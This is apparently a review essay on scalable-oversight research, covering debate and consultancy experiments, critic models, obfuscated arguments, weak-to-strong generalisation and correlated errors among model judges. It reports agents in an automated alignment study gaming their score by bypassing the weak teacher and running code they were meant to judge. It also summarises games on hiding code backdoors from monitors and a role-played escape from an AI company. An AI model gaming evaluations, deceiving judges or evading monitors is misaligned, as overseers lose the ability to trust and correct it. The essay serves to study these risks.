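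The judge then asked the honest debater how Pashkov had framed the Cubans, and told the dishonest debater to quote the whole passage about the sale. The honest debater quoted a line where Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The dishonest debater's quote included the sentence where the invoice ends up in Pashkov's pocket. The judge ended up assigning a 99% probability to the right answer.

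Another judge considered the same question with one human adviser, whom the researchers had assigned to argue for the wrong answer. The adviser relied on the "disturbance" line. The judge was suspicious, asked what a dishonest debater would quote for the other answer, and demanded the first and last 500 characters of the story. The adviser mentioned the arrest but ran out of quotation space partway through the passage and never supplied the line about framing. The sentence about the invoice also came up in this discussion, but nobody explained why it mattered. After eleven turns from the adviser, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, still suspecting that some evidence was missing.

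Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts for their clear contrast, so the examples don't show how common that contrast is. Their analysis of all the judges' mistakes is better evidence. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest adviser.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

In the first experiments on QuALITY, debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). Parrish and colleagues published these two experiments in 2022, both with human debaters and judges. One used single-turn debates and the other used two turns. The debates' short length may be part of the reason, since a single-turn debate gives nobody a chance to reply. In the later New York experiment, a third of the mistakes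 in debates came when the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind.

Michael and colleagues used longer debates and found that judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they had a single adviser (a "consultancy"). The difference, based on 154 debates and 96 consultancies, was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers added the single-adviser condition partway through the project, so the two groups were not perfectly matched.

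When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the advantage disappeared. Judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with one adviser. GPT-4 debated poorly, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It was also bad at deceiving judges. When GPT-4 was the only adviser, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, and only 74% if it argued for the right one. Dishonest human advisers fooled their judges 40% of the time. Adding an opponent helps less when judges can already tell that a lone adviser is being dishonest.

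Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got much better debates from GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each turn, and a model standing in for the judge selected the most persuasive. The debates ran for three rounds, and software again checked quotations against the story. The human judges were 21 annotators who had passed a training phase.

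| Experts | Judges | Debate, % correct | One adviser, % correct | No help, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84 | 74 | not measured |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78 | 80 | not measured |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88 | 78 | 60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Models | 76 | 54 | 48 |

The 88% is close to the 89% that Khan and colleagues took as the minimum accuracy of people who can read the story. Their judges could also tell fairly well when they were right. Discarding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. The New York judges were less reliable when highly confident. Verdicts they gave with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

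Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the experts were. Model judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because persuasion helped the side with the right answer more than it helped the other side, but the same judges became less accurate when a lone adviser was more persuasive. These results are the best evidence in these experiments that debate could keep working as models improve, though they come from one kind of task.

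The quotations may explain much of the effect. In a further test with model judges, accuracy fell when the debaters had to argue without quotations and was highest when they gave only quotations, so the arguments on balance helped the dishonest side. Jain and colleagues later found something similar in fact-checking, where people did best with quotations and no verdict. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without a way to verify evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. A supervisor checking a new scientific claim often won't have a trusted text to quote from.

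### When nothing is withheld

Withholding a story from the judge creates a gap in information, but a more capable system may also reason better than its supervisor. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models of equal or lower ability as judges.

On tasks with a hidden article, every judge except the weakest was more accurate with debate than when guessing unaided, but judges were even more accurate when they could read the article. On text questions with nothing withheld, the two judges that best represented a weaker supervisor did little or no better with debate than when answering alone. The strongest judge, which was the same model as the debaters, did worse with debate than without it.

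The researchers read 24 debates in which this judge had reached the wrong verdict. Twelve came from a logic task, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the dishonest argument, but the judge failed to use it.

All of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, which current systems far outperform. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) is a newer study in which people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Both groups were more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser, and debate helped people with mainstream views more. When mainstream judges remained wrong, their confidence grew about twice as much with one adviser as with debate (20.0% against 9.9%).

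Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. No text was hidden from the judges. Each human judge chose between two statements, read one debate with three short turns per side, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

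This result is useful because it doesn't depend on withheld evidence or certified quotations, but it is weaker than it first looks. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve than the other group. The percentages imply 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the other, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could be chance. Accuracy of 57.6% on a question with two options is also far from reliable supervision.

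Combining several judges' answers in a vote weighted by confidence did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. But when Carro and colleagues asked about a related claim that the debate had not covered, the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% was not significant, so it is unclear whether people had corrected their wider beliefs. Results were mixed for model judges in the same study.

### An adviser who has to be wrong half the time

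Most of these comparisons used assigned consultancy, in which the researchers told the lone adviser to argue for the wrong answer in half the cases. A judge who always believes the adviser then scores 50%. In the open consultancy described earlier, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for, so the same judge gets the score the adviser would get alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-article questions that Kenton and colleagues used. Letting the adviser choose could therefore raise this judge's score from 50% to 88% without making the judge any better at spotting errors.

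The New York results show how much this matters. Judges were right 60% of the time when a human adviser argued for the wrong answer. For the overall figure to be 74%, judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the adviser was honest. Now suppose the advisers had been right on 88% of questions instead of half:

0.88 × 88% + 0.12 × 60% ≈ 85%

That is slightly above debate's 84%, although the judges in this calculation are as easy to fool as before. Real judges would probably trust an adviser more if they knew it was usually right, and the questions a good adviser gets wrong are likely to be harder than average. The calculation still shows that we can't tell from debate's ten-point lead whether debate would beat a competent assistant giving its own opinion.

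Assigned consultancy is still useful as a worst case of training on human feedback, which is why Michael and colleagues designed it. It also gives researchers as many wrong answers to study as right ones. But it doesn't match how people usually use these systems. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

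Kenton and colleagues also compared open debate with open consultancy. In open debate, one debater argues for the answer it prefers and an opponent has to argue for the other. In open consultancy, a single model argues for the answer it chooses. On the hidden-article tasks, overall accuracy was higher with open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

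But overall accuracy hides two opposite effects of adding an opponent. Judges in a debate were much more likely to notice when the model had chosen a wrong answer, but the opponent also persuaded them to reject some right ones. Catching more wrong answers may justify losing some correct verdicts if the verdicts will be used to train the model. Someone who only wants the best available answer today may do better to trust a model that is right 88% of the time.

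Another baseline, double consultancy, isolates what the debaters' replies contribute. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge in this setup reads a case for each answer, but neither adviser sees the other's case, so any advantage debate has over it must come from refutation. *Confirmation bias* reports that double consultancy was the strongest baseline in that study. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant loss when they cut debates from three rounds to one. So far, much of the benefit seems to come from hearing both sides, and less from the exchange that the original proposal relied on.

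### Critics and invented errors

If the exchange between debaters adds little, a single critique might do nearly as well as a debate. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that criticisms written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries. Larger models wrote better criticisms, but their own summaries were also harder to criticise, so a critic has to improve at least as fast as the model it checks.

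OpenAI's CriticGPT study (McAleese et al., 2024) applied the idea to computer code with deliberately inserted bugs. Inserting bugs makes a critic much easier to score because the researchers know in advance what it should find, but a critic that is good at finding these bugs may still miss the kinds of mistakes that models make by themselves. Critiques again helped people find errors, but the critic also reported problems that didn't exist. A critic that reports more problems tends to find more of the real ones but also report more false ones.

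A critic that catches more bugs may also raise more false alarms. Suppose 20 of 100 programs contain a bug. A cautious critic flags 10 of those 20 and 4 of the 80 bug-free programs, so 10 of its 14 warnings are real. An eager critic flags 18 of the 20 but also 32 of the bug-free programs, so only 18 of its 50 warnings are real. An experienced programmer might prefer the eager critic and dismiss the false alarms. Non-experts most need a critic's help but can't identify the false alarms, so they would either reject a lot of good code or start ignoring the warnings.

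*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics with much newer models against the harder baseline. One model solved a problem and argued for its solution. In the debate version, a second copy of that model said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and the judge could see the whole problem. The gains below are in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

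| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over open consultancy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant |

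In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic might name an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can work through that case. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once a critic joined in. It treated the critic's disagreement as something to summarise rather than check.

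In the successful pairings, judges with a critic approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. I think their condition is also hard to check where it matters most. Checking whether a critic is better than the judge requires correct answers, which these researchers had in the form of hidden solutions and test cases. For a medical opinion or a research plan, experts would first need to build such a test.

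### Arguments too long to refute

In most of these experiments, researchers told existing models to debate. The 2018 proposal was to train models by debate, which is a harsher test because training reinforces any strategy that wins, honest or not. Early results are mixed. Self-play training, in which a model debates copies of itself, improved judges' accuracy in the 2024 study named above. Carro and colleagues cite work by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training with a weaker judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Kenton and others as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

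Beth Barnes's 2020 post *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* describes a more basic problem. In the original theory, an honest debater defeats a false argument by picking out its faulty step. The debate then narrows to that step and continues until it reaches something simple enough for the judge to check. This fails if the honest debater can't find the faulty step. A dishonest debater can cause this by making a long argument with an error that neither side can locate.

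Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must be true, and each looks 99% likely. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance of holding (0.99^100). The honest debater can be right that the conclusion is probably false, yet have no good objection to any particular step. This looks the same to the judge as a sound argument that the opponent has failed to refute.

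One of two formal replies is doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2023. In their protocols, an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. Polynomial means that the work grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem. The guarantee assumes that an honest argument for the right answer exists and can be made within that limit. It doesn't apply if a model reached a correct answer through something closer to intuition and can't break it down into such an argument.

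Brown-Cohen and colleagues weakened that demand in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, but doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover must then challenge those estimates. A prover who has buried an error without knowing where it is can't reliably show that any of the estimates is wrong, so burying the error no longer helps the dishonest side. The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with roughly comparable computing effort.

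An honest prover is sure to win only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. The 100-step argument is very unstable. If the estimate for each step drops from 99% to 98%, the chance that the conclusion holds falls from 37% to 13%. The protocol provides no way to distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both. Rejecting a true argument is safer than accepting a false one, but it means the reply works only for truths that have some stable argument made of parts the prover can solve. Nobody knows how many important questions have such an argument.

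The experiments on judges provide little evidence about this objection, because their debates were too short for anyone to hide an error among a hundred steps. Michael and colleagues hoped that judges who couldn't follow a complex argument would at least remain uncertain, which would prevent a confident mistake. That depends on judges recognising when they can't follow an argument, and the judges in their study were overconfident when they felt most sure.

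## Can a weaker model stand in for the human overseer?

Many of the judges in the debate experiments were language models. Using a model instead of a person shortens an experiment from weeks to hours, so a large share of the evidence on scalable oversight comes from studies with no human overseer. These studies are useful for trying out protocols, but they don't reliably predict how much a protocol would help people, because models tend to make the same mistakes as one another and can react differently from people to a persuasive adviser.

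### Replacing the person

In 2022, Samuel Bowman proposed replacing the human overseer with a weaker model and called this artificial sandwiching. Experiments with people usually take several weeks to set up. Researchers have to pilot the instructions, each question takes a participant tens of minutes, and a reliable average needs many questions. In artificial sandwiching, a deliberately weakened model plays the non-expert, a stronger model remains the assistant, and an answer key usually replaces the experts. Researchers can then try a new protocol in a few hours. They can also use any task that some weakened model can't solve alone, as long as that model can make a real attempt at the overseer's job.

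Bowman gave two examples of a weaker model standing in for the human overseer. In one, a small model judges a debate between two larger ones on exam questions. In the other, a model that can read only short passages questions an assistant model that can read a whole document, after being warned that the assistant isn't always trustworthy.

An experiment with a weaker model as the overseer can easily fail to test oversight. Suppose a small model scores 55% on a law exam, a larger one scores 80%, and the two together score 80%. The small model could have reached 80% by copying every answer from the larger one. Both models were trying to answer correctly, so the 25-point gap between them was a difference in capability. Bowman pointed out that when two models differ only in capability, the weaker one does best by asking for the answer and accepting it without checking.

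Researchers may therefore have to add the misalignment themselves. Debate does this by telling one side to defend a wrong answer, but Bowman noted that this can only test adversarial protocols. One reader suggested chess, with an assistant that plays like an expert but sometimes recommends a random or subtly losing move. Researchers could then control exactly how untrustworthy the assistant was. Bowman wasn't sure that learning from a noisy adviser was a problem specific to alignment.

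Another reader said the experiment should give the small model a goal and test whether the large model ends up pursuing it. The 2026 study of software requirements comes close to this, because DeepSeek-R1 played a user whose private wishes the other model had to discover.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

In the best-known form of artificial sandwiching, a weak model labels training data for a strong one, with no dialogue between them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, tested whether a strong model trained this way would copy the weak model's mistakes or use its own better knowledge.

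Each experiment needs three models. The weak supervisor is a small model that researchers fine-tune on correct answers and then use to label new questions. The student is a large model fine-tuned on those labels, mistakes included. A second copy of the large model, fine-tuned on correct answers, shows how well the student could have done. The result is the performance gap recovered:

Performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak supervisor)

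If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the strong model trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered 12 points of the 20-point gap, or 0.6. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as the model trained on correct answers. The measure becomes unstable when the gap is small. If the supervisor had scored 78%, one extra point for the student would change the result by 0.5.

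The formula also leaves out what the strong model could do without a supervisor. If it would have scored 72% with a good prompt, the weak labels added nothing, yet the gap recovered is still 0.6. This is plausible, because Burns and colleagues found that on many language tasks their largest models did about as well with five correctly solved examples in the prompt as with fine-tuning.

The 2023 experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times the training compute of the smallest.

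| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, such as ethics and common sense | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence (about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap) |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% with small gaps | Training through two models of intermediate size |
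| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Further training on the answers themselves, without the ratings |

The confidence method trains the student on each label but also rewards it for being confident in its own prediction, even when that prediction differs from the label. This helped most when the student was far stronger than the supervisor, and slightly hurt performance when the two were close in strength.

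Results were worst on the preference task, which is the closest to how companies align models, since reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on a model that predicts people's ratings. Burns and colleagues concluded that this kind of training would probably work poorly on superhuman models without new techniques.

Students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. Given unlimited data, a student trained to match the labels should match them perfectly, mistakes included, and recover none of the performance gap. In practice, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although plain training does nothing to discourage copying them. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for larger models to fit.

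These experiments let in a lot of expert knowledge for a sandwiching test. The supervisors had been trained on correct answers, so they were more like junior staff with some instruction than people who can't judge the task. The researchers also checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, though they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks to limit the effect of this checking.

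### From 0.23 to 0.97

Later theory helps explain why the results varied so much. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error that depend on the weak model's accuracy and how well its confidence matches that accuracy. The student can also get worse if it trains too long on the weak labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) accordingly treats the problem as one of selecting the weak labels most likely to be right and relying on those to train the student.

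How well a student learns from weak supervision also depends on its earlier training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with little data, unreliable rewards, or rewards based on a stand-in for correct answers. Models failed when their written reasoning did not support their answers, because they memorised answers instead of learning to solve the problems. Fine-tuning them on worked reasoning beforehand fixed this, while more reinforcement learning was unlikely to help. A good result under weak supervision may therefore be due more to the student's earlier training than to the supervision.

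Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) compared human researchers with AI models on the same problem. Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods for a pair of small open Qwen models and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Each copy could run experiments, share findings with the others and submit ideas to a server that returned the fraction of the gap recovered.

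Their best method also recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which had been used to develop it. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

Some of the agents gamed the task. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Another ran the code that the model was supposed to judge. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report on the project, that automating this kind of research is already practical.

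That seems fair for problems with a score that a computer can calculate. The 0.97 is much weaker evidence about oversight, because the score depends on correct answers. Each time an agent submitted an idea, the server gave it a little information about those answers, which the agents could use to adapt their methods to this pair of models. This is the outer-loop problem from sandwiching with people, with far more rounds of feedback. The mathematics result is better evidence that the agents found something general, and the failure on Claude Sonnet 4 is a reason for doubt. People supervising a system beyond their own ability would have no such score to show how much of the gap they had recovered.

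### Does the protocol reward honesty?

Studies of debate usually report how often the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this is a bad way to compare protocols because, as with open consultancy, a judge can score well by believing an accurate adviser. They call the extreme case, in which the judge always believes the adviser, OpenTrust. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge using OpenTrust would also be right more than 90% of the time.

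The usual baselines are weak too. Debate can beat a judge working alone just because it gives the judge more information, and it can beat assigned consultancy just because a debate judge always hears the true side.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring what an AI system gains by telling the truth. They run the protocol twice on each question. In one run the system argues for the true answer, and in the other it argues for the false one. Each time, they record the probability that the judge gives to the answer the system defended:

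Agent score difference = log(probability when defending the truth) − log(probability when defending the falsehood)

If the judge gives an honest system's answer a probability of 0.8 and a dishonest system's answer 0.6, the difference is about 0.29 using natural logarithms. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. A positive result means that the judge rewards honesty more than dishonesty, so training on the judge's verdicts should push the system towards honesty. OpenTrust scores zero, since the judge gives both answers a probability of 1. In a debate where two identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge sees the same arguments in both runs, so the new measure amounts to judge accuracy. The two measures can give different results for protocols with a single adviser.

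Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The stronger models were two versions of Claude 3.5, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3. The results use squared errors instead of logarithms, so the best possible score is 2.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge answers alone | 1.24 |
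| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Judge questions one adviser, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate did best, but only slightly better than ignoring the stronger model altogether. Reading one argument, which the researchers use as a simple model of training on human feedback, was no better than the judge's own opinion. Questioning an adviser was far worse. The researchers think the conversation gave the adviser more chances to manipulate the judge. However, the adviser also had different instructions, which told it that its sole goal was to convince the judge, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the conversation itself.

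In the 2022 sandwiching experiment, people did well by questioning an assistant. The assistant wasn't trying to mislead them, so the two results don't contradict each other. But the comparison shows why it would be risky to reject a protocol for people because a small model performed poorly as a judge.

The measure depends on models that will argue honestly or dishonestly when told to, but a model instructed to defend a wrong sum may be a poor imitation of one with its own reasons to deceive. The measure is also an average, so a protocol could reward honesty on 99 questions and still fail badly on the one that matters. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore suggest looking at the worst cases in future work.

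### How oversight changes with the capability gap

Replacing people with models also lets researchers vary both the overseer and the model being overseen. Engels treats oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to stop bad behaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Many models play both roles against one another, and their win rates determine one Elo rating for each model as a Guard and another as a Houdini. Under the Elo system, which is also used to rank chess players, a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to win about 9% of the time.

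Engels then plots these ratings against each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a ranking of chatbots based on which answers people vote for. The theory is that skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once more ability no longer helps. Results from a simple counting game roughly fit this shape.

Engels then tested four games that resemble oversight. In debate, where the judge is the Guard, judges got better as their general ability rose. Debaters' ratings stayed flat, as one would expect when they are competing with each other. In a game about hiding backdoors in computer code, the attackers improved faster than the Guards. More capable attackers were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding a working one. The other two games were Mafia, in which villagers try to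 identify a secret killer, and a role-played escape from an AI company.

These fitted lines can help estimate whether oversight could work in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply, and three stages with a 90% chance each have only a 73% chance of all succeeding. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels estimates a success rate of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape game. The rates fall further for stronger systems.

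The differences between games matter more than the percentages, which depend on fitted lines and simplified settings. In the backdoor games that the models actually played, even the strongest attackers won little more than half the time against the weakest Guards. It is also unclear where a person would fall on these graphs. The lines show how Guards improve from one model to the next, but a person may be better or worse at spotting a lie or a bad line of code than a model with the same general ability.

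### Models that make the same mistakes

An overseer is most useful when it gets different things wrong from the system it oversees. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because two accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. Their measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

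Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each get 80% of a set of five-option questions right and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of the questions and they will choose the same wrong option on another 1%, so chance agreement is 65%. If they agree on 79%, they exceed chance by 14 points out of a possible 35, which gives a similarity of 0.4. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers aren't counted as being in complete disagreement.

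Goel and colleagues had nine models grade 39 other models' written answers to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, even after the researchers accounted for how accurate those models were. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test. Using a different model as the judge therefore doesn't guarantee an independent opinion.

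Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks in weak-to-strong training, students also improved more when their mistakes differed from their supervisor's. Burns and colleagues had attributed such gains to the supervisor drawing out what the student already knew, but students also learned new things from their supervisors. They correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right but the same strong model got wrong even when it was trained on correct answers instead of the supervisor's.

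The usual formula for the gap recovered therefore sets its upper limit too low. Before training, the students in this study were on average 4.1 points less accurate than their supervisors. Training raised the students' accuracy by 7.4 points. Training on correct answers would have raised it by 11.2 points, and combining that with all of the supervisors' knowledge would have raised it by 14.1. From these averages, the students recovered about 46% of the gap between the supervisors' accuracy and the usual upper limit, but only 33% of the gap between the supervisors' accuracy and the higher limit.

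Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Harder questions did not seem to explain this. The evidence is a correlation on multiple-choice tests, and newer models have since overtaken most of those tested, but other studies have found much the same pattern.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority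 vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Adding more model overseers would not help much if they all approved the same mistake.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. When something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, and how often that occurs depends on the questions. A fair test would give people and models the same questions.

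### What fails to transfer to people

A model overseer has usually learned from much of the same text as the model it supervises, and often through similar training. If a myth about a medical treatment is common online, both models may have learned it as fact, while a nurse who has seen the treatment fail might object. In this respect, experiments with model overseers could underestimate how well people would do the job, because people have different knowledge and make different mistakes.

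Experiments with weak model supervisors could also overestimate people. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans think, because they learn from human writing. A strong model trained on human labels might therefore find it easy to reproduce human mistakes. The student models in the 2023 experiments had no comparable practice at imitating small language models, which may be why the larger students ignored so many of their supervisors' errors. Nobody knows which of these effects is larger, so no simple correction can turn a result with models into a prediction about people.

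A few studies have tested both people and models as judges of similar material. In Khan and colleagues' experiments on hidden stories, debate beat a single adviser by 10 points with human judges and by 22 with model judges. Researchers who tested only models would have ranked the two protocols correctly but overestimated debate's advantage with human judges. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, debate improved people's judgements but had mixed results with weaker models, so researchers who tested only models might have abandoned a protocol that helped people.

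Some of the most practical problems don't appear in these experiments. A model will read ten pages of search results if they are in its prompt, whereas Jain and colleagues suspected that their human raters had ignored the longest material. People also get tired, misunderstand instructions and change their minds about what they want. Bowman thought one of the main drawbacks of artificial sandwiching was that researchers get no practice dealing with real participants, and still intended to put experiments with people first.

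Burns and colleagues suggest a direct check in which eight- or nine-year-old children supervise today's strongest models, to see whether the results resemble those with weak models as supervisors. Children know less than the strongest models about almost everything, but they make the kinds of mistakes humans make.

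## Can sandwiching still inform us once models pass the experts?

Researchers can easily find non-experts, even if they end up recruiting children, but it is harder to find experts who can judge the result more reliably than the model could. Models now outscore individual experts on some tests that experts wrote to be hard. Researchers can still build experiments with answers they trust, mostly by giving the judges information that the overseers lack. But since Cotra first drafted her proposal, people have disagreed about how much we could infer about far stronger systems from a good result.

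### GPQA and the shrinking margin

David Rein and colleagues published GPQA in 2023, partly so that researchers could run realistic oversight experiments. It has four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the subject. Other specialists in the same subject got 65% right. Skilled non-experts, who had similar training in other fields, got 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. GPT-4 scored 39% at the time, which placed it between the two groups, as sandwiching requires.

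In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 96% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that specialists largely agreed on and most non-experts got wrong. The specialists' 65% comes from a larger set, and they would do better on questions chosen for their agreement, so subtracting 65 from 96 would exaggerate Astra's lead. Still, a specialist who answers a Diamond question without help is now probably wrong more often than the model.

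The question writers supplied the answer key, so it doesn't depend on that specialist, and GPQA can still score a sandwiching experiment. But it leaves almost no room for an overseer to improve on the model, since a score of 96% means that Astra missed about eight questions. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had other specialists go through the Diamond set for *FindTheFlaws*, and set aside seven questions on which those specialists disagreed with the question writers. These may not be the questions Astra missed, but an overseer who "corrected" the model on them might only be matching a faulty key. By the formula given earlier, to beat a model that is right 96% of the time, a person working with it has to be more than 24 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

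Researchers could still run the experiment on an older model that experts outperform, but the result wouldn't show whether the same technique works on the models people use now.

### Handicapping the overseer

Researchers can make the overseers worse instead of looking for better judges. The experiments on QuALITY stories did this by hiding the story or limiting reading time. Anyone who has read a story carefully can check an answer about it, however capable the model is, so careful readers can serve as the reference group for much longer than chemistry experts can. Time limits can also work for other tasks. For example, an overseer might get ten minutes to assess a legal argument that the reference group spends a week on.

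Recchia and colleagues doubt that success under such restrictions will carry over to complex real problems. Hiding a text creates a gap in information rather than in reasoning, and in Kenton and colleagues' study, most of debate's benefit disappeared when no text was hidden.

### Letting a computer check the answers

Some tasks don't need a human judge. A computer can run a program against test cases or check a formal proof, and this works just as well when the model writes better code than any programmer. The experiment follows the usual sandwiching design as long as the overseers don't see the results until the end.

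However, these tasks are not the "fuzzy" ones that Cotra called for in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). A protocol that helps people supervise code that has a hidden test suite may not help them supervise medical advice.

Mechanical checks also don't always settle which answer is correct. Recchia and colleagues had to drop two programming problems because the correct output depended on which interpreter ran the program. For their Lojban questions, a parser confirmed that one sentence in each pair was grammatical and the other was a scrambled version of it. One of the two Lojban experts still objected to 18 of the 48 questions, arguing that both sentences broke rules of the language. The other replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking those rules makes a sentence ungrammatical.

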